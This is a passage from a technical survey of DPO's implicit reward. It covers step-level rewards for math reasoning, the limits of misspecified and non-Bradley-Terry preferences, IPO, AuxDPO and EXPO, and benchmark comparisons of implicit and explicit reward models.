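They also tested what the theory implies for search. A program that searches for high-reward text normally needs a separate value function to judge unfinished candidates. If the DPO policy is optimal, its probabilities already include those values, so the program can look for the most probable text. Beam search does roughly this by extending several candidates at once and keeping the most probable. GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries on 256 posts. With five candidates, DPO's summaries beat the dataset's preferred summaries 10 to 15% more often than with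 one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and won less often. Searching more widely with accurate values shouldn't make the results worse, so the learned values were probably wrong for some of the text that the wider search found.

### Step rewards from whole-solution labels

Mathematics is a harder test because a program can check final answers. A model that scores finished solutions is called an outcome reward model, and one that scores each step is a process reward model. Process reward models are often better at picking good solutions, but step labels take a lot of work to produce. Math-Shepherd, an automated method, restarts a language model after each step and checks how often it reaches the right answer. With ten steps and eight attempts per step, it generates 80 continuations per problem.

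Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained only on labels for finished solutions. As the reward of a step, they used β times the summed log ratios of its tokens. They justify this with an identity for the first $t$ tokens of a response:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t})}\Big[e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}\Big]$$

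The right side of the formula is an exponential average of the implicit rewards over every way the reference model could finish the response. The formula holds because the exponentiated implicit reward of a finished response is the prefix's probability ratio times the continuation's, and the continuation's ratio averages exactly 1 over the reference model's continuations.

As Yuan and colleagues stress, the identity doesn't depend on the training loss, so it holds even for two language models that nobody trained on preferences. The identity makes the scores of prefixes consistent with those of finished responses, but both can be wrong.

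β determines what kind of average this is. In the two-token example, the rewards after A are 1.10 and 0, with a plain average of 0.55. The exponential average is 0.69 at β = 1. It would be 0.56 at β = 10, close to the plain average, and 1.03 at β = 0.1, close to the maximum. Math-Shepherd's labels can use either extreme, the share of attempts that succeed or whether any of them succeeds. Yuan and colleagues argue that the share is too low when a weak model fails to finish good starts, that the maximum is too high, and that a value in between could be more accurate.

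Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of about 33,000 math problems. Yuan and colleagues trained the same model on these solutions with four losses, all using the same log ratio with β = 0.05. DPO and NCA used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. KTO, another preference loss, and ordinary cross-entropy used single solutions. The cross-entropy loss uses σ(r̂) as the probability that a solution is correct.

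Three language models then wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in a standard test set. Each scorer rated a solution by its worst step and picked the solution with the highest rating. The three models averaged 39.1% with a single attempt and no scorer.

| Scorer | Labels used in training | Accuracy of chosen solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's own log-probabilities | None | 45.8% |
| KTO | Single solutions | 45.7% |
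| Math-Shepherd, same training problems | Steps | 47.8% |
| Cross-entropy | Single solutions | 48.4% |
| NCA | Pairs of solutions | 49.4% |
| DPO | Pairs of solutions | 50.4% |

DPO did best. Preparing the data and training the Math-Shepherd model took about 39 times as much compute as for the cross-entropy model. Yuan and colleagues write that all four implicit reward models beat the baselines, but KTO did worse than their own Math-Shepherd model. Llama without any reward training also gave more than half of DPO's gain over a single attempt. Choosing among finished solutions is only an indirect test of step scores, since a scorer can choose well without locating the error in each bad solution.

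The policies mostly got worse at solving mathematics problems themselves. The Llama model got 45.2% right before training, 25.8% after DPO and 28.6% after training with cross-entropy. KTO, which produced the worst scorer, was the only loss that improved the policy, to 46.6%. A policy that was optimal for a reward based on correctness should have improved. The DPO policy's lower accuracy suggests that its implicit reward is high for some wrong solutions, presumably ones that the other language models rarely wrote.

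### Step rewards during reinforcement learning

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) introduced PRIME, which uses these token scores in reinforcement learning. The policy generates several solutions to a problem, and a checker marks the final answers. PRIME then updates the implicit reward model on those marks so that it keeps up with the changing policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the policy's update combines the token scores with the final result and compares each solution with the others for the same problem. PRIME uses the same log ratio as DPO but trains its reward model with cross-entropy instead of the DPO loss.

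Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME improved the average score on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the version trained only on example solutions. The resulting model also beat Qwen's own instruction-tuned model on seven benchmarks, though it was trained on a tenth as much data. Reinforcement learning with checked answers would have helped even without token scores, so the 15.1% doesn't measure how much the implicit reward added.

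*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared PRIME with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which was given only the checked answers as reward. Averaged over five math benchmarks, PRIME scored 0.7 and 0.9 points higher than GRPO on two Qwen models and 0.3 and 0.6 points lower on two Llama models. These results don't suggest a large benefit from the token scores, though the two algorithms differ in other ways and the paper proposes a competing method.

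Cross-entropy on outcomes requires each outcome to be clearly right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) instead applies a DPO-type loss to pairs of complete attempts at a task, such as a series of actions by a software agent. The reference model is the previous version of the policy, and each action gets its own log-ratio reward.

### Training on prefixes

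Gao and colleagues object to these methods because the loss constrains only the total log ratio of a finished response, while search, step scoring and reinforcement learning use the log ratios of its parts. Many ways of dividing the total among the tokens fit the labels equally well.

The two-token example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the training data contain only a comparison between A with its better continuation and a response that starts with B. Under the optimal policy, the reward margin is 0.69 + 0.41, or 1.10. Another policy picks A with probability 3/4 and then chooses between the continuations at random. Its margin is also 1.10, so it has the same DPO loss. But this policy gives all the credit to the first token, so A with its worse continuation gets a reward of 0.41 instead of −0.41.

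Yuan and colleagues' identity doesn't solve this problem, because it makes a prefix's score depend on the implicit rewards of all its completions, and the training data contain only a few of those completions. Gao and colleagues suspect that the scores then reflect formatting and other features that happen to correlate with success.

Their solution keeps the log ratio but trains it on every prefix. The score of the first $t$ tokens is the average log ratio per token, times β:

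$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the scoring model. The loss, averaged over all prefixes, is $-\log \sigma(\bar v_t - m)$ if the solution ends in a correct answer and $-\log \sigma(-\bar v_t - m)$ if it doesn't. The constant margin $m$ pushes the two groups' scores apart. Labeling a prefix "correct" means only that one continuation from it succeeded, so the prefix may still contain wrong steps. Over many solutions, the score should come to reflect the chance of success.

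Gao and colleagues compared this prefix-value model with DPO and cross-entropy on four base models. They tested how well each method chose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions and, on the ProcessBench benchmark, how well it found the erroneous step in a solution. The table gives average accuracy for choosing solutions and average F1 scores for finding errors.

| Base model | Choosing: DPO | Choosing: cross-entropy | Choosing: prefix-value | Finding errors: DPO | Finding errors: cross-entropy | Finding errors: prefix-value |
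|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 | 25.1 | 28.1 | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.9 | 20.3 | 20.7 | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

Prefix training barely changed how well most of the models chose solutions, but it clearly improved how well they found errors, which is what we would expect if the objection is right. EndoRM takes token rewards from the fine-tuned model without further reward training. It found errors better than DPO or cross-entropy did on the two smallest models, scoring 30.6 and 30.2.

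DPO's low scores may also come partly from unfamiliar text, because the solutions in ProcessBench have a different format from the ones used in training. The prefix-value model has its own margin and scale as well. Without the margin, the 0.6B model still scored 37.0 at finding errors, but its accuracy at choosing solutions fell to 26.1, no better than DPO's.

On the 0.6B model, DPO was better at finding errors when Gao and colleagues used the log ratio of each step alone (27.8) than when they used the log ratio of everything up to the end of the step (23.2). This fits the theory, in which the running total is a value and a single step's contribution is an advantage.

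The better scores also helped in reinforcement learning, at least on the Qwen models. With rewards from checked answers alone, GRPO averaged 14.5 on the 0.6B model. Adding a DPO-trained reward gave 14.0, and adding the prefix-value reward gave 16.3. On the 8B model, the corresponding averages were 33.5, 34.3 and 36.3. On the Llama models, the prefix-value reward added half a point or less. When the reward model was updated during training without correcting for the imbalance between right and wrong answers, its accuracy on the 1B model quickly fell towards chance, and the policy did worse than with a frozen reward model.

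Even the prefix-value model reveals little about individual tokens. Gao and colleagues cut solutions off at random points, tried the five most probable next tokens and let the policy finish each version once. Across 2,500 such branches, the score of the whole prefix predicted success moderately well, with an AUC of 0.64, which means that a successful branch outscored an unsuccessful one 64% of the time. The change in score from the added token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because one token rarely decides whether a long solution succeeds and a single attempt is a noisy measure of the token's effect.

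## When the implicit reward is not the reward behind the preferences

Preference labels constrain the log ratio of a whole response more tightly than the log ratios of its tokens. Even so, the implicit reward of a whole response is sure to match the reward that produced the labels, up to a function of the prompt, only if four conditions hold:

- The model can express any probability distribution over responses.
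- The preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards.
- The data compare all the relevant responses, with enough labels to show how often each one wins.
- Training reaches the minimum of the loss.

No real training run meets all four conditions. RLHF with an explicit reward model needs some of them too, so a failure of DPO isn't always specific to the implicit reward.

### When the model cannot express the reward

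A language model may have billions of weights, but there are far more possible responses, so the model can't set each response's probability independently. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study what DPO does under misspecification, which means that no setting of the weights yields the reward that produced the preferences.

Suppose labelers compare the same two responses many times. The average DPO loss on that pair is then the entropy of the labels, which training can't change, plus the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the predicted one. Minimizing the loss over all pairs therefore gives

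$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,p_{r}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards the model can express, $p_r$ is the preference probability predicted by a reward $r$, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$ in the data. DPO projects the true reward onto $\mathcal{R}$, with the comparison counts as weights. If $r^*$ is in $\mathcal{R}$, the counts don't matter, because $r^*$ is the best fit under any weighting. Otherwise, the counts determine which errors remain in the fit, and more data with the same proportions doesn't remove them.

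### An example with three responses

Gopalan and colleagues construct a small case in which this goes badly. One prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single weight θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third.

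The model has only one weight, so it can't raise A without lowering B. The implicit reward of A exceeds that of C by βθ, and the true difference is 1, so comparisons of A with C push βθ towards 1. Comparisons of B with C push it towards −2, and comparisons of A with B push it towards −0.5, so no value of θ fits all three kinds of comparison.

The table shows the policy DPO reaches with β = 2 and unlimited labels. The last row is the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective for the true rewards.

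| Training | βθ | A | B | C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost only A against C | 1 | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.88 |
| DPO, almost only A against B | −0.5 | 25% | 42% | 33% | 2.09 |
| DPO, almost only B against C | −2 | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.43 | 27% | 41% | 33% | 2.08 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | −0.67 | 23% | 45% | 32% | 2.13 |

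When almost all comparisons are between A and C, the best response becomes the least likely and the expected reward falls below the reference model's, even though the labels contain no mistakes. The implicit reward also ranks A above B, the reverse of the true order. In the row with the highest expected reward, 2.42, the policy has moved so far from the reference model that the KL penalty is 0.53. Subtracting the penalty leaves 1.89, which is also below the reference model's 2.00.

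If the other two comparisons are equally common, θ moves the wrong way once A against C makes up more than about 65% of the data. But pairs drawn at random from this reference model would make all three comparisons equally common, and DPO would then move θ the right way. The failure can therefore occur only if the pairs come from some other source, such as responses written by different models.

With a smaller β of 0.1 and data that mostly compares A with C, the DPO policy would almost always write A, for a reward of 2.00, the same as before training. RLHF would almost always write B, for a reward of 3.

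These results concern the exact minimum of the loss, so they don't depend on the training algorithm. Other researchers, by contrast, have traced likelihood displacement, a fall in the probability of chosen responses, to individual gradient steps.

### Why RLHF can avoid this failure

RLHF fits the preferences with an explicit reward model that is separate from the policy. The reward model can give A, B and C any three scores, and with enough labels it learns the true differences in reward even if one comparison is much rarer than another. The policy's limits matter only in the next stage, when reinforcement learning searches for the best policy the language model can express.

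That stage can't lower the expected reward if the optimization succeeds. The reference model is one of the available policies, and its KL penalty is zero, so its objective equals its expected reward. The best available policy has an objective at least that high, and since its KL penalty can't be negative, its expected reward is at least that high too.

This argument assumes the true reward is known. In practice, the reward model can be wrong, and RLHF may then raise the learned reward while lowering the true one. The best policy RLHF can reach may also be very different from the ideal one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes cases where a simple program can check whether a response is valid, but no language model that writes one token at a time can match the reference model's distribution over valid responses. A limited model therefore harms both methods, but it distorts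 the reward estimate only in DPO.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues repair DPO by adding an adjustable offset δ to the reward of every response in the training data. The margin inside the loss becomes

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta(x,y_w) - \delta(x,y_l)$$

If the offsets were unconstrained, they could fit the labels on their own, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalizes offsets that would change the policy RLHF produces. When β is large and the policy stays close to the reference model, RLHF's update depends on the reward only through the average, over the reference model's responses, of the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability. Adding an offset to the reward then leaves the RLHF policy unchanged if the same average, with the offset in place of the reward, is zero.

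In the example with three responses, this means the offsets for A and B must be equal. Subtracting 1 from the true rewards gives 1, 2 and 0, which we can split into an implicit reward of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 and offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. All three comparisons now fit exactly, but only at βθ = −0.5, so the comparison counts no longer affect the result. RLHF's exact answer at β = 2 was −0.67. The two answers agree only in the limit of large β, but language models are often trained with β at 0.1 or below, where this guarantee may not apply.

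Gopalan and colleagues experimented on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one setting, they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on other benchmarks. In the other, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B answered MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions correctly. DPOP is another variant of DPO, and IPO is discussed below.

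| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

DPO on UltraFeedback made the model worse at several subjects, including history (from 38.1% to 32.6%) and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%), while AuxDPO improved both. Gopalan and colleagues also tested whether the policy gave the better of two responses the higher score. On *RewardBench 2*, training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B by 8% relative to the untrained model, while training with AuxDPO raised it by 18%. But on MMLU-Pro pairs, IPO gave the 1-billion-parameter Llama model a larger gain than AuxDPO did after the same training (14.6% against 12.5%).

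These are large gains, but it's unclear how much comes from fixing misspecification. The offsets also let the model leave a mislabeled or very hard pair unfitted, which could help even if the model could express the true reward. The best evidence that fixing misspecification helped is AuxDPO's clear advantage when only the last block of the network or a small set of added weights was trainable, since misspecification should be worst there. Nobody has measured how far the true reward lies from the rewards that a full-sized language model can express. These tests also measure the policy's answers and probabilities, not the implicit reward itself.

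### Preferences that no reward can reproduce

Even a model that could express every distribution would fail to fit preferences that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, analyze this problem using the log-odds of each preference, $f(y,y') = \log \frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)}$. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds equal the difference in reward, so for any three responses

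$$f(y_1,y_2) + f(y_2,y_3) + f(y_3,y_1) = 0$$

The converse also holds. If the sum is zero for every three responses, some reward reproduces the preferences exactly.

This rule fails when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose one labeler ranks three responses P, Q, R, a second ranks them Q, R, P, and a third ranks them R, P, Q. Each labeler is consistent, but two out of three prefer P to Q, two out of three prefer Q to R, and two out of three prefer R to P. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the best-fitting rewards are all equal and DPO leaves the policy unchanged.

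Preferences can also violate the rule without forming a cycle. If P beats Q 73% of the time and Q beats R 73% of the time, both log-odds are 1, so P should beat R with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. If P beats R only 73% of the time, no reward fits all three probabilities. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting reward keeps the order P, Q, R but predicts 66% for P over Q, 66% for Q over R and 80% for P over R.

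Wills and colleagues average the square of the sum over random sets of three responses and call the result the triangle-curl, $\mathcal{I}$. With unlimited capacity and data, the loss can come within $\mathcal{I}/24$ of the lowest value that any predictor could reach. If all true and predicted probabilities stay between δ and 1 − δ, it can't come closer than $\delta^2 \mathcal{I}/6$, however large the network. (This δ is just a small number, unrelated to AuxDPO's offsets.)

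In the example without a cycle, drawing the three responses at random with replacement gives $\mathcal{I}$ = 2/9, so the unavoidable error is at most 0.009, compared with a loss of about 0.6. The general bound allows the ranking accuracy to be up to 14 percentage points below the best possible, although in this example it equals the best possible. Developing a way to estimate the triangle-curl from real preference data remains future work, so we don't know how large this error is in practice.

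An explicit reward model can't represent cyclic preferences either, because it also assigns one number to each response. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when the Bradley-Terry model is false, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite and the policy is unrestricted. Cyclic preferences are therefore a reason to doubt rewards in general, including explicit ones.

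### Unanimous labels

The requirement that rewards be finite causes more trouble in practice, because fitting unanimous labels requires an infinite reward margin. The optimal DPO policy then gives the losing response zero probability, regardless of β or how much the reference model favored that response. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic.

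Reward depends on the log-odds that a response is preferred, and these rise steeply near certainty. Raising the probability from 95% to 98% therefore adds about as much reward as raising it from 50% to 73%.

Small samples of labels are often unanimous, even though true preferences rarely are. If 80% of people prefer a response, three labels will all favor it 51% of the time. With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous, and the size of the margins depends on when training stops. So the fourth condition, full optimization, helps only when the data contain enough labels to show how divided people are.

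Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF copes better than DPO with such data because explicit reward models underfit it. Developers regularize these models, so their scores stay finite and the KL penalty works as intended. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the Bradley-Terry reward with a response's average probability of beating a response drawn from the data distribution. This win rate always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't outweigh the penalty without limit. Training minimizes

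$$\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit reward margin widens, while the IPO loss is lowest when that margin is exactly 0.5. With two responses, a uniform reference model and unanimous labels, DPO gives the preferred response a probability of 100% for any β. IPO gives it a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 99% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10.

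For an IPO model, β times the log ratio therefore estimates a win rate, not a Bradley-Terry reward, and applying the logistic function to it does not give a preference probability. A win rate also depends on which responses an answer is compared with, so a mediocre answer scores well if the data contain mostly poor ones. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO because IPO's solution separates the effect of how responses are sampled from the effect of the reference model.

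Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible responses. Its protection looks incomplete with language models. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), which proposes a competing method, trained models with IPO and DPO on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested them on common-sense reasoning and mathematics. Both did significantly worse than the model from before preference training. This isn't surprising, since a fixed margin for the training pairs doesn't constrain the model on other text.

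### Responses missing from the data

The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so it can leave the implicit rewards of other responses undetermined. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate this with a uniform reference model over three responses, the third of which never appears in the data. Their example concerns IPO, but the same problem arises in DPO. Suppose β = 1 and the true reward difference between the two compared responses is 1. A policy with probabilities of 49%, 18% and 33% fits perfectly, but so does one with 0.7%, 0.3% and 99%, which almost always writes the unjudged response. In the second policy, the unjudged response has an implicit reward of 1.1, and the better of the two judged responses has −3.8.

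These policies fit the data equally well. In a language model, the same weights determine the probability of every response, so training on two responses also changes the probability of the third. Whether it rises or falls depends on the network.

Rare responses cause similar trouble even when the implicit reward is accurate on average. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), by Song and colleagues, gives a counterexample in which, as Gopalan and colleagues summarize it, an implicit reward is close to the true one but its policy is far from the reference model. To illustrate, suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model writes a particular response once in a million attempts. If the policy writes it half the time, its implicit reward is only 1.3. Suppose its true reward is 0, like that of all other responses. The squared error averaged over the reference model's responses is then tiny because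 this response is so rare among them, even though it makes up half of the policy's output.

RLHF would detect this problem because it computes the KL penalty on text that the policy generates. The penalty here would be about 0.62, with no gain in true reward. DPO computes its log ratios only on stored responses, so it may never detect the problem.

Song and colleagues therefore argue that DPO needs global coverage, which means there is a constant $C$ such that no policy the model can express makes any response more than $C$ times as probable as the reference model does. This is a demanding condition for text. If the reference model gives a 300-token answer a log-probability of −150, $C$ must be at least $e^{150}$, or about $10^{65}$, to allow a policy that always writes that answer. Xu, Fu and colleagues also argue that DPO can fail without strong coverage, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for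 LLM Alignment?* (2024).

The counterexample shows that a bad reward can have a low error, but Gopalan and colleagues object that it's unclear whether DPO training would ever output that reward. They also point out that coverage isn't enough. In their example with three responses, the reference model gives each response a probability of one third, so $C$ is only 3, but DPO still lowers the probability of the best response.

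### The case against implicit rewards

Hu and colleagues argue for dropping the implicit reward from training. Their main theorem covers any loss that, like those of DPO and IPO, depends on the policy only through its probability ratios to the reference model. It applies when the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Under mild assumptions, if minimizing such a loss brings the policy closer to ideal where the reference model was poor, it must also move the policy away from ideal where the reference model was good.

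The log ratio is zero whenever the policy equals the reference model, and training on almost any preference data pushes the ratio away from zero. Suppose labelers prefer one of two responses 73% of the time, and the reference model already writes them 73% and 27% of the time. Hu and colleagues consider this ideal because it reflects the preferences in proportion. DPO with β = 1 adds a margin of 1 to the reference model's log-odds, so the policy ends up writing them 88% and 12% of the time.

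They propose two losses under the name EXPO that preserve such a policy. One of them is

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the pairs, plus λ times a separate KL penalty, where λ is a constant that plays the role of β. In a test with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, and with a very small λ, EXPO recovered these proportions. DPO and IPO put almost all the probability on the best response. Pythia-2.8B models trained with EXPO also beat those trained with DPO and IPO when GPT-4 compared their responses with the chosen responses in a dialogue dataset.

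Defenders of DPO can reasonably reply that the theorem concerns the policy, not the reward. In the example with 73% and 27%, DPO's implicit reward margin is exactly 1, which is the correct log-odds. The policy shifts because the RLHF objective favors responses with higher rewards, and RLHF with a perfect explicit reward model would shift it in the same way. Anyone who wants a policy that reflects preferences proportionally should therefore object to the RLHF objective, whether the reward is implicit or explicit.

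It's also doubtful that proportional policies are ideal for text. If a sensible answer beats any given string of gibberish 99.9% of the time, a proportional policy makes each string of gibberish about a thousandth as probable as the answer. There are so many more strings of gibberish than sensible answers that the policy would almost always write gibberish. In DPO, the reference model prevents this by giving gibberish a very low probability. EXPO has to rely on its KL penalty, and its policy approaches the proportional policy as that penalty goes to zero.

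EXPO does not entirely avoid implicit rewards either. The loss above equals $-\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$, which is the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's log-probability as the reward.

The objections about single labels and early stopping do bear on the reward, and DPO's defenders can't answer them with algebra. But a reward with the wrong scale may still rank responses well, and we can check whether it does on held-out pairs.

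## How accurately the implicit reward ranks responses

To check a reward on held-out pairs, we compute the reward of both responses in each pair and count how often the chosen response scores higher. This share is the ranking accuracy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, count a tie as half a correct answer:

$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{(x,y_w,y_l) \in \mathcal{S}} \Big( \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y_w) = r(x,y_l)\big] \Big)$$

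Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of test pairs, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The result depends only on which of the two rewards is larger.

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The highest achievable accuracy is usually below 100% because labels are noisy. If 80% of people prefer the better response in every pair, and each pair is labeled by one person, even a perfect reward agrees with about 80% of the labels. Small test sets also make the measured accuracy less precise. With 200 pairs, an accuracy of around 70% has a standard error of about 3 points.

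### What makes a comparison fair

If an explicit reward model and a DPO model start from the same language model and are trained on the same preference pairs with the same loss, any difference in their ranking accuracy comes from how they compute the reward or from the training settings.

It is hard to choose equivalent training settings for explicit reward models and DPO. A learning rate that suits one may not suit the other, because an explicit reward model has a new linear layer to learn and the size of each DPO update depends on β. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) therefore tuned each method separately. The explicit models did best with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and one pass through the data, while DPO did best with 1 × 10⁻⁶, two passes and β = 0.03.

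In Lin and colleagues' search over settings, validation accuracy for Gemma-7B on one dataset ranged from 80.0% to 81.4% for the explicit model and from 78.1% to 80.5% for DPO. A careless choice of settings could therefore lower the implicit reward's accuracy by more than 2 points, which is nearly as large as the average gap they later found.

Razin and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of training passes for both methods and checked that both fitted the training data about equally well. This rules out one method having learned less from its training pairs, but it doesn't show how well each method would do with its own best settings.

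### The first systematic comparison

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned three models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, on one of three preference datasets:

- UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged responses from several language models to a wide mix of prompts
- Chatbot Arena, in which people voted on conversations with two models
- HH-RLHF, in which people compared responses in conversations with Claude

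They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets: the other two training datasets, Nectar (more chat), WebGPT (answers to questions from a Reddit forum) and a set of summaries. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

| Model | Trained on | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
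|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 | 74.6 | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 64.1 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 64.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 | 75.3 | 68.3 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 | 79.9 | 69.0 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 | 81.1 | 64.6 | 62.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
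| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 | 81.7 | 69.2 | 66.4 |

On the dataset used for training, the explicit reward model beat the implicit one in 52% of comparisons, about what we'd expect if the two were equally good. On the other datasets, it won more than 90%. Lin and colleagues estimate that the implicit reward is on average 3 percentage points less accurate than the explicit model on unfamiliar data, and at most 7 points less accurate.

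The average gap between explicit and implicit rewards is much smaller than the effect of changing the dataset. When the dataset changed, accuracy averaged over the nine rows fell from 76.6% to 66.3% for the explicit models and from 76.7% to 63.5% for the implicit rewards. Anyone who moves a reward model to new data should therefore expect to lose ten points or more with an explicit reward, and about three more with an implicit one.

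The figure of more than 90% also makes the result look more uniform than it is, because it averages over the five unfamiliar datasets. In Lin and colleagues' separate results for each dataset with Gemma-2B, the implicit reward scored higher than the explicit model in 4 of the 15 cases, by at most 1.3 points. For example, after training on Arena, it was slightly better on UltraFeedback and Nectar. The explicit model's largest lead was 5 points, on Nectar after training on HH-RLHF.

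These datasets differ in many ways at once, so Lin and colleagues also ran two narrower tests with Gemma-2B. To test prompt shift, they trained the models on summaries of Reddit posts and had them rank summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The same labelers had judged both kinds of summaries. To test response shift, they took prompts from UltraFeedback, as in training, but used new responses written by two versions of Llama-3-8B and labeled by GPT-4. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests.

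Their results on *RewardBench* are less consistent. The table shows Gemma-2B's scores on the whole benchmark and on its reasoning section, which consists of mathematics and code.

| Trained on | All sections, explicit | All sections, implicit | Reasoning, explicit | Reasoning, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 56.3 | 60.1 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 68.5 | 61.6 | 70.3 | 65.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 69.4 | 63.8 | 83.0 | 71.7 |

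The implicit reward was nearly 12 points better at reasoning after training on Arena, but 11 points worse after training on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues call the Arena result surprising and say that reasoning needs further study because none of their training sets tested it.

### Changing the words or changing the task

Razin and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of change in the test data. A token-level shift keeps the meaning of the responses but changes their words. A domain shift changes the kind of task. (Yong Lin, the first author of the earlier comparison, is also an author of this one.)

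The experiments used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was trained on either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. Training was repeated three times with different random seeds, and every model was tested on 200 pairs from each of seven test sets.

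GPT-4.1 created the token-level shifts by paraphrasing the UltraFeedback test responses with as little overlap in wording as possible, and by translating them into French and Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. For models trained on UltraFeedback, mathematics and code count as domain shifts. For models trained on RewardMATH, the mathematics pairs from *RewardBench* count as a token-level shift, while chat and code count as domain shifts.

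| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
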